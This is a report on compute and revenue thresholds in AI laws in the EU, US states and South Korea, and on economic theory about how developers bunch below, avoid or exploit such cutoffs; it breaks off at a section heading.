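# How Thresholds in AI Regulation Affect Developer Behavior and Market Concentration

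## What AI laws measure and where they draw the line

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence rarely cover everyone who builds it. Most apply, or become stricter, only above a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing used to build a model or a certain level of company revenue in the previous year. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three American states had enacted AI laws of this kind, and Congress was considering more. A firm near a threshold may respond by holding back its growth, changing what it counts, merging with a rival or leaving the market. It may also pay to comply when smaller competitors cannot afford to. Economists have studied such responses for decades in tax, labor and banking law. How firms respond to the newer AI laws depends first on what the laws measure and how much changes at the threshold.

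California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose two companies have each trained a model with twice that amount, and one had revenue of $490 million last year while the other had $510 million. Both are "frontier developers" under the statute, which is reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing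 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The company with $510 million is also a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must include summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, and run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of most of these duties. This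 penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the company with $490 million does not face the same fine if it neglects its shorter list of duties.

A third company, with $100 billion in revenue and no model above 9 × 10^25 operations, would owe nothing under the Act.

### Training compute and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. To train one, a computer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicted each next fragment, and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the error. All of this is multiplication and addition. One such calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of operations in the whole process. (FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip, looks almost the same on the page and is a different quantity.)

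Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^25 FLOP, and one with a trillion takes about 10^26.

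These figures are further apart than they look. Each step in the exponent multiplies the figure by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach 10^23 operations in under three hours, 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. Real runs take longer because clusters lose a good part of their capacity to waiting and faults.

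A compute cutoff also needs a rule about which operations count. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, and it includes those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. New York and Illinois use the same words. Under official European guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the legally responsible provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The American statutes contain no such fraction.

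### Four kinds of cutoff

Lawmakers measure four things. The first is compute, a property of the model that a developer can estimate before training starts.

The second measure is money, usually the company's revenue. California's test is whether a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, had combined annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer that first passes $500 million in March 2027 therefore doesn't become "large" until January 2028, by which time it may have grown a great deal. The first version of New York's law instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

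The third measure is the number of users. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. South Korea counts users for a lesser purpose. A foreign AI company must appoint a local representative if it has a million daily users in the country or exceeds certain revenue thresholds.

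The fourth measure is capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as worded at ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act's best-known number, 10^25 FLOP of compute, only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that figure as carrying systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives the Act's explanation of high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard therefore rises as the best models improve, while the compute figure stays the same until someone amends it.

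The American laws also take capability into account, but they let companies choose the capability levels at which they will act. The laws themselves set only the compute and revenue figures that determine which companies are covered. Large frontier developers must then describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

### The cutoffs enacted by December 2026

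| Law | Status | Cutoff | Duties that begin there | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative only) | Technical documentation, summary of training data, copyright policy | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
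| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | In addition: notice to the Commission, model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same ceiling |
| EU AI Act, reliefs for smaller firms | Extended on 27 July 2026 | Fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million | Below the line: simpler documentation, priority access to a supervised test environment | Not applicable |
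| California SB 53, frontier developer | In force since 1 January 2026 | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency report, incident report in 15 days, ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protection | None in the Act's penalty clause |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | In force since 1 January 2026 | The same, plus over $500 million in gross revenue with affiliates in the preceding calendar year | In addition: published framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, anonymous staff channel | $1 million per violation |
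| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Both California cutoffs | Close to California's, with incident reports in 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only) |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Both California cutoffs | Close to California's, with incident reports in 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement, pay a fee and hire an outside auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only) |
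| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring, report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU sets the lowest thresholds. The European Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The final version raised it to 10^23, and the law firm Freshfields says fewer models will qualify as a result. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* equates the final figure with a model of about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The threshold is only a guide, so a versatile model below it may still count, while a speech-transcription model above it is too narrow to qualify. The duties at this level are mostly paperwork and apply from the date given in the Commission's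 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Above 10^25 FLOP, providers are presumed to have heavier duties. They must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Revenue plays no part, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 comes under the same presumption as Google.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which is based on the consolidated text, still classifies models by high-impact capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the package simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", a newer category for firms one size up. The size limits in the table come from the Commission's definition of a small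 mid-cap, which a Council of the EU paper describes as covering firms up to three times the size of small and medium-sized enterprises. None of this relief changes the 10^25 threshold. The package also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, power to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines and periodic penalties, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

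New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum in which she objected that it would burden large models "without adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the test of $100 million in computing costs with California's test of $500 million in revenue. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Accounts of the law from before March 2026 therefore give the wrong cutoff and penalties. In October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed 1 January 2027 as the start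 date for the transparency duties.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes beyond California by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Large developers also fund the office that supervises them in "pro rata shares", but the statute does not specify how to calculate the shares. A company just over the threshold will pay little if the regulator divides the cost by revenue, but as much as the largest developer if it divides the cost equally. The act exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research.

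Illinois added the most expensive single duty, a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted material. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Lawmakers say California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that sells nationwide can hardly avoid all three states, so their shared pair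 of cutoffs comes close to a national rule.

South Korea's AI Basic Act left the compute threshold to a decree, which set it at 10^26. The duties resemble the European ones for systemic risk, but the penalty differs. A developer risks the fine of 30 million won only if it defies an order to correct a violation, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

The burden of crossing these thresholds varies widely. Under the American state laws, a developer that passes 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must produce a short report on each model, report incidents and avoid false statements. Serious developers already publish much of this, and a model card, the customary fact sheet for a new model, counts as the report if it contains the required items. The burden rises sharply at $500 million in revenue. The fines are still modest, since $1 million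 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can owe it. Most of the expense comes from writing the framework, running the assessments and paying the auditor. A developer that breaks its own framework also violates the law in all three states, so each additional commitment in the framework adds legal risk.

The maximum fine in Europe is much higher. It is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. The same maximum applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, so a company that crosses the 10^25 threshold takes on more duties but does not face a higher maximum fine.

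### What pending federal bills would measure

Congress has enacted no cutoff of its own. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. The House sent it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps 10^26 operations as the entry line and then sorts developers by revenue and spending together, both counted with affiliates over the preceding 36 months:

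- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

The spending test would determine most of which developers fall into the lower of these tiers. A laboratory that had raised and spent $4 billion while earning $100 million over three years would count as large under the federal bill but would not fall into California's upper tier. A laboratory that spent the same amount and sold nothing would not fall into either category.

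The duties increase with each tier. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones would also need a framework, registration and a yearly audit, and a federally licensed verifier would continually assess very large ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost thirty times California's maximum. The Commerce Department would review the cutoffs at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as that clause's target.

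A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would apply a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require any developer above a set amount of compute to submit its models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

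### Why lawmakers exempt small developers

One reason to exempt smaller companies is that much of the cost of obeying a rule does not grow with the company. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with one customer as for one with a million. If compliance cost $1 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million and 0.2% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. The other reason is the assumption that larger models can do more damage and larger companies reach more people, so a rule covering only the largest prevents most of the harm at a fraction of the total cost. California's legislature gave both reasons when it wrote of tracking risks from "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

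Exemptions create a difficulty for firms that outgrow them. This is partly why the EU extended its reliefs to mid-sized firms, and a 2026 European Parliament report cites the Commission's concern for enterprises that "outgrow the thresholds" of the small-business definition. The assumption about harm may not last either. In the same findings, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. It also ordered the California Department of Technology to review all three definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

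## What economic theory predicts at a cutoff

An American AI developer's duties increase sharply when its revenue passes $500 million. Economists call a jump like this a notch. The total cost of regulation rises all at once at the cutoff, so a firm just above it is worse off than one just below. At a kink, only the cost of further growth rises, so a firm just past the cutoff pays almost nothing extra. Notches therefore give firms a much stronger reason to stay below the cutoff. How many firms do so depends on the size of the jump and how much growth they must give up to avoid it.

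### A notch in revenue

Suppose a company earns 20 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue and owes $10 million a year in compliance costs once its revenue passes $500 million. With revenue of $500 million, it earns $100 million. With $510 million, it earns $102 million but has only $92 million left after compliance costs. Its profit returns to $100 million only when revenue reaches $550 million, because it needs another $50 million of revenue to earn the $10 million it owes. Any revenue between $500 million and $550 million leaves the company worse off than stopping at $500 million.

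The width of this losing range, W, is the yearly cost, F, divided by the profit on an extra dollar of revenue, m:

W = F ÷ m

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive the same expression for taxpayers in Pakistan, where moving into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's entire income. In their version, F is the jump in tax and m is the share of each extra rupee that the taxpayer keeps. They call the range "strictly dominated" because people in it could take home more money and have more free time by earning less.

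Some companies that would have grown past $550 million will also stop at the cutoff. The example assumes that every extra dollar of revenue is equally profitable, but a company often wins its last customers with discounts and expensive marketing. Suppose instead that the profit on an extra dollar falls steadily, from 20 cents at $500 million to nothing at $600 million. Without the rule, the company would grow to $600 million, and the last $100 million of revenue would bring in $10 million of profit. The rule also costs $10 million, so the company does equally well by stopping at $500 million. If the profit on an extra dollar falls at the same rate for other companies, all those that would have grown to between $500 million and $600 million will stop at the cutoff, and those that would have grown larger will still do so. This produces bunching, an excess of companies just below the cutoff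 with a gap above it.

A kink has a much weaker effect. Suppose the law charged 2 cents on each dollar of revenue above $500 million, or $10 million for a company with $1 billion in revenue. A company earning a steady 20 cents per dollar would pay $1 million at $550 million in revenue, but would still be $9 million better off than at $500 million. If profits tail off as before, only companies heading for $500 million to $510 million would stop at the cutoff, because only they would earn less than 2 cents on the next dollar of revenue there. Kleven and Waseem show that even people who hardly respond to tax rates have reason to bunch at a notch, though they would not bunch at a kink.

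Growth changes the calculation. A company growing 10% a year takes one year to get from $500 million to $550 million. A company that triples its revenue every year gets through in about a month. The times vary with the cost of the rule and the company's profit margin:

| Yearly cost | Profit per extra dollar | Losing range | Time to cross at 10% growth a year | Time to cross if revenue triples yearly |
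|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 cents | $500–505 million | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| $10 million | 20 cents | $500–550 million | 1 year | 1 month |
| $10 million | 5 cents | $500–700 million | 3.5 years | Just under 4 months |
| $50 million | 20 cents | $500–750 million | 4.3 years | Just over 4 months |

The fast-growing company also gives up far more by stopping. If it held its revenue at $500 million for a year instead of tripling it, it would save $10 million in compliance costs and lose $200 million in profit. A developer that makes no profit is usually growing to earn later profits or a higher valuation, so its current margin of zero, which would make the formula's range infinite, understates what it gains from growth. If investors value it at ten times its revenue, an extra $50 million of revenue adds $500 million to its value, so it has little reason to give up that growth to save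 $10 million a year.

California's test also uses revenue for a whole calendar year, so a company that grows from $300 million one year to $900 million the next never reports a total inside the losing range. A slow-growing company on course for, say, $505 million has the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold. It could delay slightly more than $5 million of sales until January, which would avoid a year of the heavier duties and save $10 million, even if it exceeds the threshold the following year.

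Small delays of this kind can add up when a cutoff lasts for decades. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, explain why with a simple model in which firms are either small or large. Suppose 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small, so in the long run half of all firms are large. If a cutoff deters one in five of the firms that would have grown, only 8% of small firms grow each year and the share of large firms settles at 44%. The shortfall extends far above the cutoff, because firms have to cross it to become very large. Jysmä and colleagues estimate that a payroll tax notch in Finland, which lasted from 1973 to 2009, reduced the number of firms above the cutoff by 18%, and they find a shortfall even among firms more than eight times the cutoff size. The AI cutoffs are too new to have had an effect like this.

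### A notch in training compute

A developer close to 10^26 operations faces a similar choice about its next model. If it trains a smaller one, it gives up some quality. Engineers often measure quality by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. Loss falls as compute rises, but slowly. As an illustration, suppose that

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and k is a constant. Under this formula, only the ratio between the planned run and the smaller one matters. A developer that cuts a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 raises its loss by about 1%, and saves more than a sixth of its computing. Cutting from 10^27 to 10^26 raises the loss by about 12%. The same percentages apply at the European cutoff of 10^25, since the ratios are the same.

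Whether a developer gains by trimming a run depends heavily on how much its customers care about small differences in quality, because loss changes so slowly with compute. Suppose a 1% difference in loss is worth $5 million to the developer, after subtracting the savings on computing, and crossing the cutoff costs $10 million. Trimming then pays if it raises the loss by less than 2%, which is true for planned runs up to about 1.5 × 10^26. If a 1% difference is worth $20 million, trimming pays only for runs up to about 1.1 × 10^26. If it is worth $1 million, the limit rises to almost 7 × 10^26.

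Developers are therefore most likely to trim training compute if they planned to land just above the cutoff and compete on price or a specialty. A leading laboratory that planned to use ten times the cutoff would lose much of the model's value by staying below it. Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, and a frontier developer may pay a great deal for a small improvement.

More efficient training methods can let a developer stay below a compute cutoff without making its model less capable. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with 18% less compute, it can train at 0.99 × 10^26 operations, just under a 10^26 cutoff, and get the model it had planned to train at 1.2 × 10^26. The public then faces an equally capable model without the safeguards required above the cutoff.

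The American state laws apply their heavier duties only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue cutoffs, so a company can avoid those duties by staying below either one. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a planned training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would reduce the run's compute, while one with a 10^27-operation model and $505 million in revenue would look for ways to lower its reported revenue.

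### Other ways to stay below the line

Slowing sales and shrinking a model are real reductions, but companies often have easier options. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, ranks responses to taxes by how readily people make them. Changes in timing come first, then accounting changes and other forms of avoidance, and last, changes in how much people work or save. Wall Street firms, for example, had paid a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two-thirds at the start of the next. When the top American income tax rate rose between 1992 and 1993, they reversed the proportions. An AI developer can similarly delay invoices until January or postpone the last stage of a training run until a rule changes.

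A company can also change what gets counted. This is avoidance if the change is lawful, and evasion if the company reports falsely or hides something. A company might argue that money a reseller collects is not its own revenue, or that the computing it used to generate training data was not part of training. Slemrod observes that taxes often fall on a proxy for the thing that matters, and that people can alter the proxy without altering the thing itself. The same can happen with revenue and compute, which are both proxies for danger.

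Firms also redesign products to fit a category. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. A developer could similarly train several specialist models below a compute cutoff instead of one general model above it.

Splitting an asset or a company to stay below a threshold works wherever the law treats the pieces separately. Jerusalem charged a higher property tax rate on the whole of any apartment over 120 square meters, and Slemrod reports anecdotes of people who bought two smaller adjacent apartments and knocked down the wall between them. California blocks the simplest corporate version of this by counting the combined revenue of companies under common control.

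A revenue cutoff slightly discourages small rivals from merging into a larger competitor that would cross it, and slightly encourages companies already above it to merge. Two companies with $300 million each in revenue pay nothing under the rule, but would pay the assumed $10 million a year if they merged. Two companies with $510 million each already pay $10 million a year apiece, and would save up to $10 million a year by merging if they could share one framework and one audit.

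A company can also leave a market, and will save money by doing so if its profit there is smaller than the cost of compliance. If it makes 20 cents of profit per dollar of revenue and compliance costs $10 million a year, leaving saves money when local revenue is below $50 million. A company that already complies with a similar law elsewhere can reuse most of that work, so it will stay in markets where its revenue is lower.

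Some firms, however, want to be covered. In New Zealand, businesses earning less than NZ$60,000 a year need not register for the goods and services tax. Those with large expenses may wish to register anyway, because registered firms can reclaim the tax on what they buy (Creedy 2016, *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*). A small AI developer might likewise adopt a safety framework because its customers ask for one.

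### How economists measure bunching

To find out how far firms respond, economists compare the number of firms near a cutoff with the number they would expect without it. Kleven and Waseem sort taxpayers into income bands 100 rupees wide and count the people in each. They leave out the bands around the notch, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend the curve across the gap. The curve serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of the distribution without the notch. The excess of people over the curve just below the line is the bunching, B. If the height of the curve at the cutoff is h, the average response Δ follows from

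B ≈ h × Δ

Suppose the curve predicts one firm per $1 million of revenue near a $500 million cutoff, and there are 40 more firms just below the cutoff than it predicts. The notch has then drawn in firms from a range above the cutoff that is, on average, $40 million wide.

Some firms will not respond even when they would gain by it, because they do not know the rule or cannot adjust in time. Economists can count these firms at a notch, since no well-informed firm that is free to adjust should be in the losing range. If half the expected firms are still there, the response without these obstacles would be twice as large, or $80 million. In the Pakistani data, about 90% of wage earners in the losing ranges remained there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem also found that people's underlying sensitivity to tax was small. For the self-employed, a 10% fall in the share of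 income they keep would reduce earnings by only 1 to 3%. They still bunched heavily because a small change in income is so costly at a notch.

Bunching estimation assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the cutoff. The World Bank's Development Impact blog calls this assumption crucial, since without it researchers need other evidence to estimate how many people moved. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx 2018) shows that, even with many observations, the usual techniques can mislead when a firm's size this year depends on its size last year, or when firms respond by dropping out. When applied to charities, these techniques overstated the bunching.

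There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers. If twelve developers had revenues spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $100 million to $100 billion, the expected number between $500 million and $550 million would be about 0.17, and that range would be empty about 85% of the time even without a rule. An empty range is therefore not evidence that firms are avoiding the threshold, and neither is a single company with revenue of $495 million.

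Developers also cannot set the size of a training run as finely as a taxpayer can adjust an income, because they have a cluster of a certain size for a certain number of weeks. A developer choosing between 0.6 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations may pick the smaller run to escape the rule, and no bunching will appear just below 10^26. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Lockwood and colleagues, 2022) models people who can choose only from a few opportunities that happen to come along. Bunching then spreads out around the cutoff, and some people who would rather be below a notch remain above it. According to the abstract of another version of the paper, simulations suggest that the usual methods may understate how strongly people respond in such cases and give too much confidence in the result. For AI developers, changes in a company's own plans and accounts are likely to be better evidence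 than the shape of the distribution of run sizes.

### Where theory would put the cutoff

The simplest theory of where lawmakers should set a threshold ignores how firms will respond to it. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter*, argues that the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow in proportion to its size, while part of the cost is fixed, so the costs may exceed the benefits for small firms. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, derive a rule for setting the threshold of a tax that firms charge on their sales. When firms' sizes are fixed, the best threshold balances the extra tax that a lower threshold would bring in against the cost of collecting it.

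The same calculation can be applied to a safety rule. If the rule could prevent 2 cents of harm per dollar of a developer's revenue and cost $10 million per developer, the cutoff should be $500 million in revenue. At 10 cents of preventable harm, it should be $100 million. The actual amount of preventable harm per dollar of AI revenue is unknown, and catastrophic harm may not be proportional to revenue.

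When firms can change their size, a cutoff can distort how much they produce. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) models a government that spends a fixed amount on every firm it taxes. Exempting small firms saves the government money, but some larger firms shrink to qualify, leaving no mid-sized firms. The paper shows that the exemption can still be worthwhile. In the model, the government should raise the cutoff until the extra production cost from exempting one more firm equals the administrative cost it saves. A cutoff so low that it exempts only a few firms is worse than no exemption, because those firms lose about as much profit by shrinking as they save in tax, and the government loses revenue. The model does not let firms split up, so it leaves out one way they could stay exempt without producing less in total.

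*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) replaces the tax with a rule that makes each unit of output less harmful. The most efficient firms produce more than the cutoff and comply, a middle group produces exactly at the cutoff, and the least efficient produce less. If the government raises the cutoff slightly, a few more firms reduce their output to that level and escape the rule. This can reduce total harm, because those firms produce less. Suppose a regulated firm making 100 units that each cause $1 of harm drops to 40 unregulated units. Total harm falls from $100 to $80 if each unregulated unit causes $2 of harm, but rises to $120 if each causes $3.

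The same reasoning explains why, in Kaplow's model, higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher cutoff. A firm that is indifferent between staying above the cutoff and shrinking below it would lose as much profit by shrinking as it would save in compliance costs, so the only direct effect on society is the change in harm. It may even be best to exempt no firms, however expensive the rule is, because if firms cause a great deal of harm even when they comply, society can gain when compliance costs make them produce less.

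Kaplow's model ties harm to output, which fits pollution better than AI. A developer that holds its revenue at $500 million instead of $550 million sells the same AI model to slightly fewer customers. If the danger is that one customer misuses the model or that someone steals it, almost all of the danger remains and the safeguards are gone. A developer that responds to a compute cutoff by training a weaker model does reduce the danger a little, unless better methods restore the lost capability.

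Any notch also gives firms an incentive out of proportion to the harm at stake, since a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. Slemrod describes research on taxes and subsidies that change in steps with a car's fuel economy. These policies rewarded carmakers with an average of $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, although the benefit to society was about $800. Carmakers close to a step spent too much on small improvements, while those far from one had little reason to improve, and the net effect was a loss to society.

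### How a costly rule can help a large firm

A large firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) sets out this theory and compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. Raising rivals' costs is more credible than predatory pricing, works even if the rivals stay in business, and does not necessarily require market power in the usual sense. Suppose a rule adds 1 cent per unit to a large firm's costs and 5 cents to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals sell less and the market price rises by 3 cents, the large firm makes 2 cents more on every unit. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the idea to rules that benefit particular interests.

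Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the usual theory deals with variable costs, which grow with each sale. Much of the cost of a safety framework or an audit is fixed. A fixed cost does not make the next sale more expensive, so a rival that stays in the market has no direct reason to raise its price. The large firm benefits only if the cost drives a rival out or keeps a new one from entering.

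The effect can be large when profits are small. In the standard textbook model of a market with a few identical firms, four firms might each earn $64 million before fixed costs of $60 million, leaving each with $4 million. If only three firms shared the market, each would earn $100 million before fixed costs. If a new rule adds $10 million to every firm's fixed costs, each of the four firms would lose $6 million, so one leaves. The other three then make $30 million each after fixed costs of $70 million, and customers buy about 6% less in total, at higher prices.

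An exemption can reverse this. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) models French labor rules that begin at 50 employees and estimates that their cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. In the model, the rules reduce demand for workers, which lowers wages. Small exempt firms gain from cheaper labor, while workers lose the most and large firms lose somewhat less.

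A large AI developer therefore has little to gain from a rule's costs if its smaller rivals are exempt. It gains more if the cutoff is low enough that the rule covers them, or if its main challengers are just above the cutoff, where a fixed cost is largest relative to a firm's size. It could also gain if a challenger stopped growing to stay exempt, but a challenger that triples its revenue every year would have little reason to stop.

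## The case for cutoffs based on training compute

Defenders of compute cutoffs argue that a developer that trains a weaker model to stay below the cutoff also trains a safer one, and that no developer can invent a more efficient method on demand. Heim and Koessler (2024) made this argument at length in *Training Compute Thresholds*, when such cutoffs were new. At the time, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no developer had officially reported one. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since put the same figure into law.

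### Why defenders prefer compute

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and their failures matter more because more people rely on them. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it to more direct measures of risk, largely because people can determine a model's training compute early and cheaply.

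A developer has to reserve chips before a training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will take. It can therefore guard the model against theft from the first day of training, before anyone can test what the model can do. Outsiders can later confirm the total from cloud companies' billing records without seeing the developer's data or the design of its model. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, as the Institute for Law and AI points out in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

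Large runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for a run of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high cutoff therefore spares start-ups and universities without anyone having to examine their accounts. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years.

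Heim and Koessler compared compute with ten other measures in what they called a first-pass ranking. Four of the eleven show the trade-off:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to get around | Known before training | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
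| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Direct estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Of compute's ratings, its high mark for being hard to get around matters most for avoidance. With a given method, a developer that cuts compute gets a less capable model, so the public gains some safety even if the developer made the cut to escape the rule. A capability test doesn't provide this assurance, because a model can score badly on a known test and still have the ability the test was supposed to measure. The Institute for Law and AI is a little less confident about compute. It expects some companies to find "creative ways" to count their operations, notes that the industry has no standard for measuring them, and mentions proposals to also monitor runs below the cutoff.

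### A first filter

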